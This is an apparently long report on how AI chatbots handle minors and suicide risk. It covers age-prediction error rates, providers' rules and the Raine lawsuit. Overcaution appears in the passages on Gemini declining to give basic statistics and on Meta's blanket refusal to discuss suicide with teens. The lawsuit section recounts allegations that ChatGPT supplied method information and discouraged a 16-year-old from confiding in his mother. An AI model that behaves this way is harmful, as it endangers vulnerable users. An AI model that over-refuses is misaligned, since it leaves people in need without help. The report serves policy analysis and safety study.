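The testers were only imitating children, and a week may be too short for a model that relies partly on long-term patterns. A real teenager with months of history might have triggered it. But a new account whose owner claims to be both 19 and 13 should surely count as uncertain. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it failed to take appropriate steps to assess whether users are children.

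### What the 12% figure means

The only public error rate for OpenAI's system comes from the press. In March 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal worries about OpenAI's plan, since postponed indefinitely, to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the *Journal* reported that the system had "at times" misidentified roughly 12% of minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* gives the same number but omits "at times", which makes it sound more like a settled rate than it may have been. Both are second-hand accounts of one newspaper report, so their agreement adds little, and OpenAI's own descriptions of the system contain no figure to compare with it.

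Even if the number is right, it covers only minors the system mistook for adults, so a system that classed everyone as a child would score 0%. The number of adults the system restricts by mistake is unknown, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teenage version soon after the launch.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Common Sense Media's test. If each of three teenagers' accounts independently had a 12% chance of going undetected, all three would go undetected in only about one in 580 tests. The 12% may come from accounts with longer histories, or from a version of the system that flagged people more readily.

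### A worked example

Age prediction involves the same trade-off as crisis detection. The balance depends on the threshold, the score above which the provider restricts an account.

OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, and The Decoder puts the number of minors at about 100 million. So suppose that ChatGPT has 900 million adult users and 100 million minors, and that all of the minors claim to be adults. At the current threshold the model misses 12% of the minors. Assume that it also wrongly flags 3% of the adults. Then:

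minors who get the adult product = 0.12 × 100 million = 12 million

adults who get the restricted product = 0.03 × 900 million = 27 million

Nearly a quarter of the 115 million people in the teenage version would be adults, even though the model correctly classifies 97% of adults. The next table shows what might happen if OpenAI moved the threshold. Apart from the 12%, the error rates are invented.

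| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors with the adult product | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25% | 1% | 25 million | 9 million |
| Current | 12% | 3% | 12 million | 27 million |
| Lower | 5% | 10% | 5 million | 90 million |

Lowering the current threshold would protect seven million more minors and restrict 63 million more adults, or nine for every minor. That is worthwhile only if leaving a minor with the adult product is more than nine times as bad as restricting an adult. It may well be if the adult loses only violent role-play and can appeal in a few minutes, but the case for lowering the threshold is much weaker if the adult loses the whole account.

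The example is unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because many minors give their real age and get the safeguards whatever the model predicts. If 60 million do, the current threshold misses only 4.8 million minors, 12% of the other 40 million. Lowering it would then catch just 2.8 million more minors but still restrict 63 million more adults. That is more than 22 additional adults restricted for each additional minor caught, up from nine. An aggressive prediction model is therefore harder to justify when more children give their real age at sign-up.

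Appeals help when an adult is wrongly placed in the teenage version, because the adult has a reason to verify their age. They don't help when a 15-year-old is placed in the adult version, since she is never asked to verify and would ignore the request if she were. To find all these minors through document checks, even flawless ones, OpenAI would have to check everyone who claims to be an adult.

### Keeping minors out or giving them a restricted product

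Google offers its Gemini chatbot to the widest range of ages, with one version for children under 13 and another for teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both "High Risk" and concluded that they were essentially the adult product with some extra safety features. Google also started using age prediction before OpenAI did. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) compares ChatGPT's system to the one Google's YouTube introduced the year before. Meta offers chatbots on Facebook and Instagram, which have teenage users. In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers, including those involving chatbots, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports.

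Anthropic allows only adults to use its Claude app. Users must confirm at sign-up that they are at least 18, and Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. It reinstates them if the user passes an age check by Yoti. Other companies may build products for minors on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic tells them to add safeguards such as age verification.

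In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first, and less as the date approached. The company planned to let them make videos, stories and streams with the characters instead, Fortune (2025) reported. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the restriction on its page about Character.AI. Adults whom Character.AI's age model mistakes for minors can appeal to Persona, much as they can on ChatGPT.

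Excluding minors makes the most sense for companions like these. A filter can remove sexual or violent content, but the product is meant to create an attachment to a character, and that attachment may itself be dangerous for an isolated teenager. Character.AI removed chat for teenagers, the feature that was hardest to make safe, but kept storytelling so that it didn't have to turn them away altogether.

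Teenagers have more to lose from being kept off general assistants. OpenAI argues that learning is one of the clearest benefits for them, and that a protected version serves them better than none. In August 2026, Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* called separate experiences for minors the right direction in principle. Two months later, after testing the product, the organisation asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version. Fowler, who works with the organisation's research institute, wants ChatGPT to be for adults only until OpenAI can show that its protections work. Both object to how this restricted version performs, so a better one could answer their objection.

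An adults-only rule would not solve the problem the testers found, because it depends on the same detection as a restricted version. If ChatGPT can't recognise a self-declared 13-year-old, it can neither move her into the teenage version nor remove her. The rule would also give honest teenagers a reason to lie. At present, a 15-year-old who types her real birthday gets a version with stronger safeguards. If she were excluded instead, she might well claim to be 18 and end up with the adult version.

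Common Sense Media noted that relatively few teenagers report using Claude, but this does not settle whether such an age rule works. Anthropic relied at the time on users to state their own age, and the small number probably has more to do with which chatbots are popular at school than with the rule.

Exclusion also makes each mistake more serious. An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a child can keep using a more cautious chatbot, while one whom Anthropic mistakes for a child is locked out until Yoti confirms their age. Exclusion may be even harder on a teenager whom Anthropic identifies correctly. If she writes that she is 15 and can't see the point of going on, she has given evidence that could close her account. A provider with an adults-only rule should at least give her a caring reply and a way to reach a person before it enforces the rule.

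Providers that serve minors could also make more use of the ages they have. Common Sense Media compared ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds and detected no meaningful difference in language, complexity or topics. OpenAI therefore seems to use only the fact that a teenager is under 18, even when it knows her exact age.

### The privacy objection

Civil liberties groups have long opposed online age checks, mainly because people ask more freely when nobody knows who they are. This objection is especially strong for chatbots. A man who wants to ask about his debts, his sexuality or his thoughts of suicide may decide not to if he first has to show his passport. He may not trust a promise that the company checking the passport never sees the conversation. People without documents, who often have few other sources of advice, may lose access altogether.

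Proton, a privacy company that sells a competing chatbot, also objects to age prediction. It argues that ChatGPT for Teens could make age checks a normal condition of using any language model, so that people of all ages have to reveal more about their identity and behaviour. Proton has a commercial interest in this argument, but the trend it describes is real. In 2026, Anthropic added a clause to its privacy policy that allowed it to demand identity documents "in certain circumstances". Some users took the clause for the start of a general requirement, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. An Anthropic employee replied that the clause affected only a small subset of users whose accounts the company had flagged, and that it gave them a way to appeal.

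Providers can answer part of the objection by collecting less. A chatbot company needs to know whether someone is over 18, not their name, address or birthday. Anthropic comes close to this by using Yoti, which deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the person's age and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona is looser, since Persona may keep the material for up to a week and OpenAI may receive a date of birth. Deletion matters because specialist contractors are attractive targets for hackers. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review age appeals.

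Predicting age requires no new data because the provider already has the conversations, but people who asked for help with a letter did not expect the company to use it to work out how old they were. The best defence of prediction is that it spares most adults a document check. That defence fails if the model flags so many adults as children that tens of millions have to submit images of their faces to get the full product back. In the worked example, lowering the threshold would raise the number of adults with a reason to do so from 27 million to 90 million.

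Others think providers check too little. Roussel (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?*, argues that minors can get around behavioural prediction and that providers should add verifiable checks. Proton points out that teenagers have also found ways past the age checks on Discord and other platforms. This weakens the case for universal document checks, because every adult would lose some privacy while some of the most determined minors still got through. Age assurance can still help, since a check that half of minors evade protects the other half.

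Before asking anyone for a passport, a provider can act on what users have already written. When testers told ChatGPT that they were 13, they gave it enough information to adjust its replies. OpenAI could use the same information to move such an account into the teenage version immediately, while still allowing an appeal. Some adults would be moved by mistake because of a joke or a line of dialogue from a novel, but far fewer than if OpenAI lowered the threshold for everyone.

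## Deciding how to answer questions about suicide and self-harm

Once a provider has some idea of a user's age, it still has to decide what its chatbot should do when a message mentions suicide. The chatbot can answer in full, answer only the safe part, refuse, give a helpline number, ask whether the user is safe, or keep talking with the user about what has happened. Most good replies combine several of these. Suppose a woman writes that her brother has killed himself, and asks how common suicide is at his age and exactly how his method works. The chatbot can give her the statistic, decline to explain the method, and ask how she is coping.

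### Four kinds of message

Many messages about suicide are research questions, such as those from a pupil writing an essay, a nurse checking the warning signs, or a father who wants to know what to say to his son. The most relevant advice for answering these is safe-messaging guidance, which tells people how to discuss suicide in public without making it more likely. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide: a resource for media professionals* (2023) advises journalists to leave out the method, avoid presenting suicide as a solution to problems, and tell readers where to find help.

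Good evidence supports the advice about methods. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of suicides after media coverage of a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% on average, and when reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. Other kinds of coverage may help. An earlier Austrian study, *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* (2010), found that suicides fell after stories about people who had considered suicide but coped in other ways. Neither study was an experiment, and both looked at mass audiences. But someone who asks a chatbot about suicide is probably at higher risk than the average newspaper reader, so a chatbot has at least as much reason as a newspaper to leave methods out. It can still discuss statistics, treatments, warning signs and literature such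 as *Romeo and Juliet*.

Some chatbots have been too cautious with questions about suicide. McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 such questions, then put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), they report that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions directly and never answered the most dangerous ones, but were inconsistent on those in between. Gemini often declined even to give basic statistics. Newer models have replaced all three, but questions of intermediate risk are still where written rules are most needed.

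Ambiguous messages belong in that middle range. For example, someone might request help with a farewell letter, or describe a terrible week and then ask about buying an ordinary household item. The chatbot can kindly ask whether anything is wrong. If 20 out of 1,000 people who send such a message are at risk, refusing would frustrate the other 980, and answering without comment would miss the 20. The question takes the 980 a few seconds to answer and gives the 20 a chance to talk, although some of them will deny that anything is wrong.

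Other users say outright that they are in distress. The 988 Lifeline, the American crisis service, teaches the public five steps for helping someone who may be suicidal: ask directly, be there, help keep them safe, help them connect with support, and follow up. A chatbot can do the first two and part of the next two, but it usually can't check on the person the next day. It also shouldn't try to work out who is in real danger and give everyone else a lighter reply. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment, because the scales predict poorly. It asks them to focus on what the person needs.

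When a user asks for the means of suicide, the chatbot should withhold them whatever reason the user gives. A suicidal crisis often passes, and a person without a lethal method at hand during the worst hours may well survive. For the same reason, clinicians talk about means to put them out of reach. A chatbot could do this too, by asking whether the user has something nearby that they have thought of using, and whether somebody could take it away for now. A filter that blocked every mention of means would also block these questions.

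### What the companies tell their chatbots to do

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has the most detailed public rules. It puts the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the "root" level, so neither users nor companies building on the model may switch it off. Under the same ban, if the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, the chatbot should respond as it would if the user had mentioned suicide.

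When a user asks for painless ways to die, OpenAI's approved sample reply refuses in half a sentence. The rest expresses concern, suggests people to contact, gives a crisis line and offers to keep listening. In another example, a user says that he might kill himself because he has let everyone down. OpenAI rejects three replies that a cautious company might have approved. One says that the chatbot is not a therapist and gives a phone number, another tells him to stay positive, and the third changes the subject. In conversations about mental health, OpenAI wants its models to avoid diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance, and to "never change or quit the conversation".

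OpenAI handles danger to others differently. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence. Ending the chat may be reasonable for a would-be attacker, but some people who write about hurting others are also thinking of killing themselves. OpenAI will need to decide which rule applies to them.

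The samples handle ambiguous questions less well. In one, a user who has lost his job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy an item that has everyday uses but could be dangerous to him. The approved reply expresses concern and recommends a helpline if he feels he might harm himself. Neither this reply nor any other sample reply about suicide asks whether the user is thinking of suicide, although that is the first of the 988 Lifeline's steps. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse an illicit request. That makes sense when a user asks about the volume of a bomb, since anyone can lie, but the purpose of asking about a user's safety is to give them a chance to talk.

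OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revised version on 29 October 2026 that reorganises the guidance around five values, including minimising harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The same could be said of the older example, a question about painless methods that hardly anyone would think ChatGPT should answer.

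OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec in December 2025, after showing them to the American Psychological Association and other experts. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, to encourage support offline, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. The models should take extra care with self-harm, disordered eating, romantic role-play and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. The last of these would apply to the invented 14-year-old whose chatbot agreed that her mother needn't know. When the danger is imminent, ChatGPT should urge the teenager to contact emergency services or a crisis line. OpenAI calls all of this intended behaviour, so the product can be tested against it but may not always meet it.

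Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm is shorter. It describes training Claude to respond with empathy, stay supportive and encourage users to contact people they trust as well as trained helpers. Anthropic's clinical reason is that people in crisis become more stable when they feel heard and less alone. The helpline banner also appears when a user is working on fiction that centres on suicide. The banner is separate from Claude's reply, so a novelist can get help with a chapter and still see the number. Anthropic is also working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which is gathering advice from clinicians and people who have had suicidal thoughts. The protocol contains no sample replies, so outsiders can't tell how Claude should handle a borderline request.

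Google's public guidelines for Gemini prohibit instructions for suicide and self-harm, including eating disorders. When the company opened its chatbot to teenagers in 2023, it said it had trained the system to recognise topics unsuitable for younger users. Neither statement covers what Gemini should do for a teenager after it declines a request. Meta changed its rules for teenagers in August 2025, after a scandal over the earlier rules.

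### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that teenagers use the same app and model as everyone else, but their accounts have different settings and instructions, extra classifiers and some interface changes.

Much of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) concerns schoolwork. It describes a study mode that guides users through a problem with questions and hints, and reminders that steer them towards this mode when they seem to want a shortcut. Teenagers or their parents can set hours when study mode is on by default. Parents who link their accounts can also set quiet hours and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, which now include eating disorders.

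The protections against harmful content are based on the under-18 principles. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and the teenager can't turn it off. ChatGPT also reminds users to take breaks, warns them before they upload private images and regularly tells them that it is an AI. OpenAI has also tightened its rules on companionship, so ChatGPT should not use romantic language with a teenager, encourage emotional dependence, or suggest that it has feelings or a body. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. These rules matter for suicide prevention because a teenager who believes that a chatbot loves her may give great weight to what it tells her about dying.

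Ortutay (2026) reported the launch in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, a headline that makes the product sound stricter than OpenAI describes it. OpenAI promises age-appropriate protections around self-harm, and under its principles the model should take extra care when discussing the subject. A chatbot that didn't talk about suicide at all would have to break off conversations that OpenAI's earlier rules prohibited it from ever quitting. Parents who read only the headline might also assume the subject can't come up.

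Parents may read other promises into the launch. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents will expect the chatbot to alert them if their child is in trouble, to avoid acting like a friend and to help with homework without simply doing it. OpenAI's wording on alerts is more limited than that. The product also fell short on crisis support, missing more than one in four of the crisis referrals called for in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests.

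The protections also end abruptly when an account leaves the teenage version, for example because its owner has turned 18. OpenAI automatically turns off "Reduce sensitive content" and ends the link to the parents' account. The user can turn the setting back on, but turning 18 is unlikely to make someone who was suicidal at 17 feel better. OpenAI could leave the setting on until the user turns it off.

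### When the rule itself is the failure

Most of the harmful outputs described so far broke a rule that the developer had tried to teach, but Meta's own rules allowed some harmful outputs. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published parts of *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable chatbot outputs for staff and contractors. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though they set some limits, such as a ban on describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

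A company that follows a bad rule will have trouble noticing, because all its checks depend on the same rule. Raters who score replies by the rule will reward the ones it allows, and training will make those replies more common. If the rule allows a chatbot to flirt with a 14-year-old, a tester who finds it doing so will record a pass. Better classifiers or more reviewers would only have made Meta apply its rules more consistently. Somebody had to object to the sentence about children in Meta's guidelines, but the people responsible for doing so had approved them.

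Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the passages about children were errors, conflicted with the company's policies, and had been removed. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. Calling the passages errors doesn't explain how several departments came to approve them. Meta did not give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders had to take the company's word for the changes.

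Two weeks later, Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or inappropriate romance, and to direct them to expert resources instead. It called the changes temporary and also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The ban on romance with children was overdue. But Meta applied the same rule to suicide, treating it as a forbidden topic even when a teenager needs help.

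Publishing the rules would probably have led parents, clinicians and journalists to spot the passage about children within days, though it would not have guaranteed better rules. Because OpenAI published its samples, anyone can see that none includes a question to the user about suicide, and can argue that they should.

### Refusal and its alternatives

Research gives little support to the fear that asking about suicide puts the idea into someone's head, though this fear might keep a provider from asking. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, reviewed 13 studies of adults and adolescents. None found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among those asked.

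Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005) ran one of the best experiments, reported in *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs*. They assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to a questionnaire either with or without questions about suicide, and surveyed everyone again two days later. Students who had been asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the rest. Among students who had previously attempted suicide, those who had been asked seemed slightly less suicidal.

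Nobody in these studies was talking to a modern chatbot, and a school has adults nearby who can help. But the New York students read the questions on an impersonal form and came to no measurable harm, so it would be surprising if the same question did damage as part of a kind reply. A bigger worry is how the chatbot responds when a user says yes. If it replies with a stock paragraph, it has encouraged the user to confide in it without being able to respond properly.

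There is less evidence on how people react when a chatbot redirects them. For *"It happened to be the perfect thing"*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most valued the experience, but some said the safety messages felt like a rejection when they were vulnerable. The participants had chosen to use chatbots and mostly liked them, so they may have minded the messages more than others would. Several of the practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed were concerned that young people could also feel rejected.

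How a chatbot offers a helpline may matter more than whether it offers one. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service. When the software detected a possible crisis, it gave some users a list of crisis services. It asked others what might stop them from using one and responded to that worry, such as a fear that the helpline would send the police. People in the second group were 23% more likely to report using a crisis service. The study relied on self-reports, but it suggests that a chatbot can make a referral more effective by addressing users' worries about it.

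The best argument for a quick refusal is that a chatbot's answers may get worse as a conversation goes on. It may start to agree too readily, and a lonely teenager may come to prefer it to the people she needs. TechRepublic notes that the American Psychological Association advises parents not to treat general-purpose chatbots as a substitute for professional care, and to take concerns about suicide to qualified people. That is sound advice for a parent who already knows, but it doesn't cover what a chatbot should do at one in the morning when nobody else knows, and a refusal won't get the user professional help. The risk from long conversations is a reason to spend the first few replies helping the user reach a person, and to keep talking while she tries.

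A chatbot could help someone die without encouraging suicide, for example by sympathising with a man in despair and then telling him where to buy what he asked for. Some critics of the standard scripts propose a lower standard that would permit this reply. Under it, a chatbot must never encourage suicide but need not follow every clinical best practice. These critics think companies write the scripts mainly to protect themselves. They have a point about the scripts, because a user who receives the same hotline paragraph four times learns that nobody is listening.

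### One message under three policies

Suppose a 16-year-old writes to a chatbot: "I'm doing a story for English about a girl who's decided to die. How would she hide it from her mum? It's kind of how I feel at the moment." The message contains a homework task, a request for advice on hiding suicidal intent, and a disclosure that the writer feels somewhat like the character.

Under the rule Meta announced in August 2025, the chatbot would not engage with the subject and would point her to expert resources. It would not give her advice on hiding her plans, which is good. But this may be the first time she has told anyone, and the chatbot would reply that it can't talk about it. She could easily delete the last sentence and try again, leaving the chatbot with less information about her.

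Under OpenAI's rules, the reply would be longer. ChatGPT should decline the part about concealment, because keeping unsafe behaviour secret is a topic that calls for extra care with teenagers. It should acknowledge how she feels, encourage her to tell someone she trusts, give her a crisis line and continue the conversation. It could also help with the story, perhaps by writing the scene in which the mother notices. But if it followed the 2025 samples closely, it would not ask whether she is thinking of killing herself.

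On Claude, both the story and the last sentence should bring up the banner. Claude, like ChatGPT, should be supportive and encourage her to contact someone. But the English homework suggests that she is too young for the app, so she could lose access under Anthropic's age rule in the middle of a disclosure.

A better reply than any of these policies guarantees would address her before the story. It might say, "I'm glad you told me that last part. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself?" If she says yes, the chatbot should ask whether she is safe tonight and who is at home, and keep talking with her while she decides how to tell them. If she says no, it can ask what has been going on and then return to the story, still leaving out the advice on concealment. Without her last sentence, the chatbot would have much less evidence that she might be at risk, because a classmate who only wanted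 a good mark might have sent the same request.

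## Noticing a crisis during a long conversation

The girl with the English story told the chatbot how she felt in a single message, but many users reveal a crisis gradually. A boy might write on Monday that he can't sleep and on Thursday that he has given his guitar to a friend, then ask on Saturday how late wedding parties usually end, because his parents will be at one. Someone who saw only one of these messages would have little reason to worry. A classifier that scores each message separately has the same problem, and making it more accurate doesn't help much, because no single message contains the evidence.

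Scoring each message separately also hides changes over time. Someone who has joked darkly about death for years may be in less danger than someone who first mentioned it last week and now brings it up every night, yet their messages might get identical scores.

### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine's parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in August 2025, in the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) quotes Adam's chats at length, but it is one side's account, and the family's lawyers chose the quotations.

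According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to learn the rules for teenage drivers. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious, and that he felt nothing even though his dog and grandmother had recently died. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and invited him to say more. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, he found it calming to know that he could kill himself. ChatGPT allegedly replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

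The Raines allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving their son information about suicide methods, sometimes together with crisis resources. On 10 March he asked whether it would consider him suicidal, and it said he was describing suicidal ideation. Between 22 March and 4 April he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts and sent photographs of injuries from two of them. ChatGPT allegedly advised him on hiding one of the injuries. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT said it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. When he then wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that somebody would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave it there.

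In April, when he was 16, he discussed a plan and a date. The Raines allege that on 10 April ChatGPT offered to help him write a letter to his parents and helped him take alcohol that night without waking them. Early on 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations and asked whether they would work. ChatGPT allegedly answered the technical question, offered to help improve the arrangement and wrote that it knew what he was asking. His mother found his body a few hours later.

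The family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation classifiers scored every message and image as he sent it. They flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning. The memory feature had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". None of this led OpenAI's systems to stop a conversation.

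In their complaint, the Raines count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as by Adam, but these numbers are weaker evidence than they look because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also contains the word. They also argue that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed textbook warning signs", which suggests that OpenAI had the scores for individual messages but never combined them.

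The classifier scored the last photograph 0%, apparently without taking into account the months of messages before it. The chatbot had those messages, and its reply indicates that it had connected the picture with suicide. But if the complaint is right, nothing the chatbot wrote could trigger an alert.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and to trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it and, in his last weeks, that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that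 the company also said he was taking a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not check either side's selection. In December, OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

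The two accounts contradict each other less than one might expect. The Raines acknowledge that ChatGPT suggested getting help when Adam wrote that he was about to kill himself, but they object to what it wrote next. A hundred referrals over seven months of heavy use don't show what the other replies contained, and the few quoted replies may or may not be typical.

His earlier suicidal thoughts may matter a great deal in deciding whether ChatGPT caused his death. But OpenAI itself says he told the chatbot about them, which suggests the company could have noticed the danger.

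### Adding up the evidence

The simplest way to combine messages is to count flags. Suppose each user sends 100 messages a week and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless messages. Users at risk write mostly about other things, so the classifier flags only 5% of their messages. If the provider acts on the first flag, it catches more than 99% of the users at risk but also acts on 9.5% of other users. If it waits for three flags in a week, it catches 88% of the users at risk and acts on only about one in 6,700 of the others.

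These figures hold only if the classifier's errors are independent, which they often aren't. A novelist writing a suicidal narrator, for example, may set off false flags all week. Waiting for a third flag would be reckless if the first message was a clear statement of intent. A sensible system would therefore act immediately on a very high score, add up the lower scores and give extra weight to a rising count.

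The count also has to carry over to new chats. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern makes them relevant. OpenAI reported that its work on context across chats improved safe responses by 39% in tests involving suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in tests involving harm to others. In its evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a mistake in a note can affect many later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but doesn't say how long. Many people would not want a lasting record that they once felt suicidal, but if notes expired after a day, most of what the Raines describe would have been lost.

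A chatbot's ordinary memory feature doesn't detect a crisis. It was switched on for Adam, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT used it to make its replies more personal while treating each new request as innocent.

When evidence of a crisis is strong enough, the provider can switch the conversation to a more careful model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending some chats with signs of acute distress to reasoning models in September 2025. These models work through a problem before replying, and OpenAI said they apply its safety rules more consistently. The user can keep talking without having to start again with a stranger. But the provider has to choose the second model by how well it handles crises, and its most capable model may not be the best one.

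ChatGPT also suggests breaks during very long sessions. These reminders are easy to provide and might help someone who has lost track of time. But OpenAI's announcements include no evidence that people take the breaks, and someone in despair at two in the morning who does take one may only end up alone. It would be more useful to suggest that they wake someone they trust, such as a sister.

The last option is to end the chat. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have done so, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted books. OpenAI has good reasons for its rule that its models should never quit such a conversation, but they assume that the conversation is doing some good. If a chatbot has begun to help with a suicide plan or to talk a boy out of telling his mother, each further reply may add to the danger. The provider can then stop the model from generating replies and show a prewritten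 message with a way to reach a person immediately. It can also block anything about methods in every later chat while letting him talk about how he feels. Without that block, closing one chat achieves little, because he can open another in seconds.

### What OpenAI's tests have found

OpenAI published its warning that safeguards can weaken in long conversations on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It also admitted that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

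Earlier tests had not shown the problem. The Raines' complaint cites OpenAI's own results for GPT-4o, the model at issue in the case. GPT-4o had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but it scored 73.5% when OpenAI used conversations of several turns.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often users write about suicide. It reports that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people (Dataconomy, 2025). It also reports that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

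OpenAI also tested an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader rated 91% of the new model's responses as complying with the company's rules, compared with 77% for the August version. The company estimated that the new model was over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. These are large improvements, but the rules themselves are open to doubt, because clinicians who judged the models' replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

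Newer results have not risen steadily from there. OpenAI now also tests its chatbot with a second language model, which plays a distressed user and responds to the chatbot's replies. This test counts every reply that breaks OpenAI's policy, whereas the standard test looks only at the final one. The next table gives the self-harm results from the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's July 2026 report on the model's testing. The older models are the "thinking" versions.

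| Model | Standard test: safe final replies | Simulated long conversations: safe replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.4% | 90.5% |

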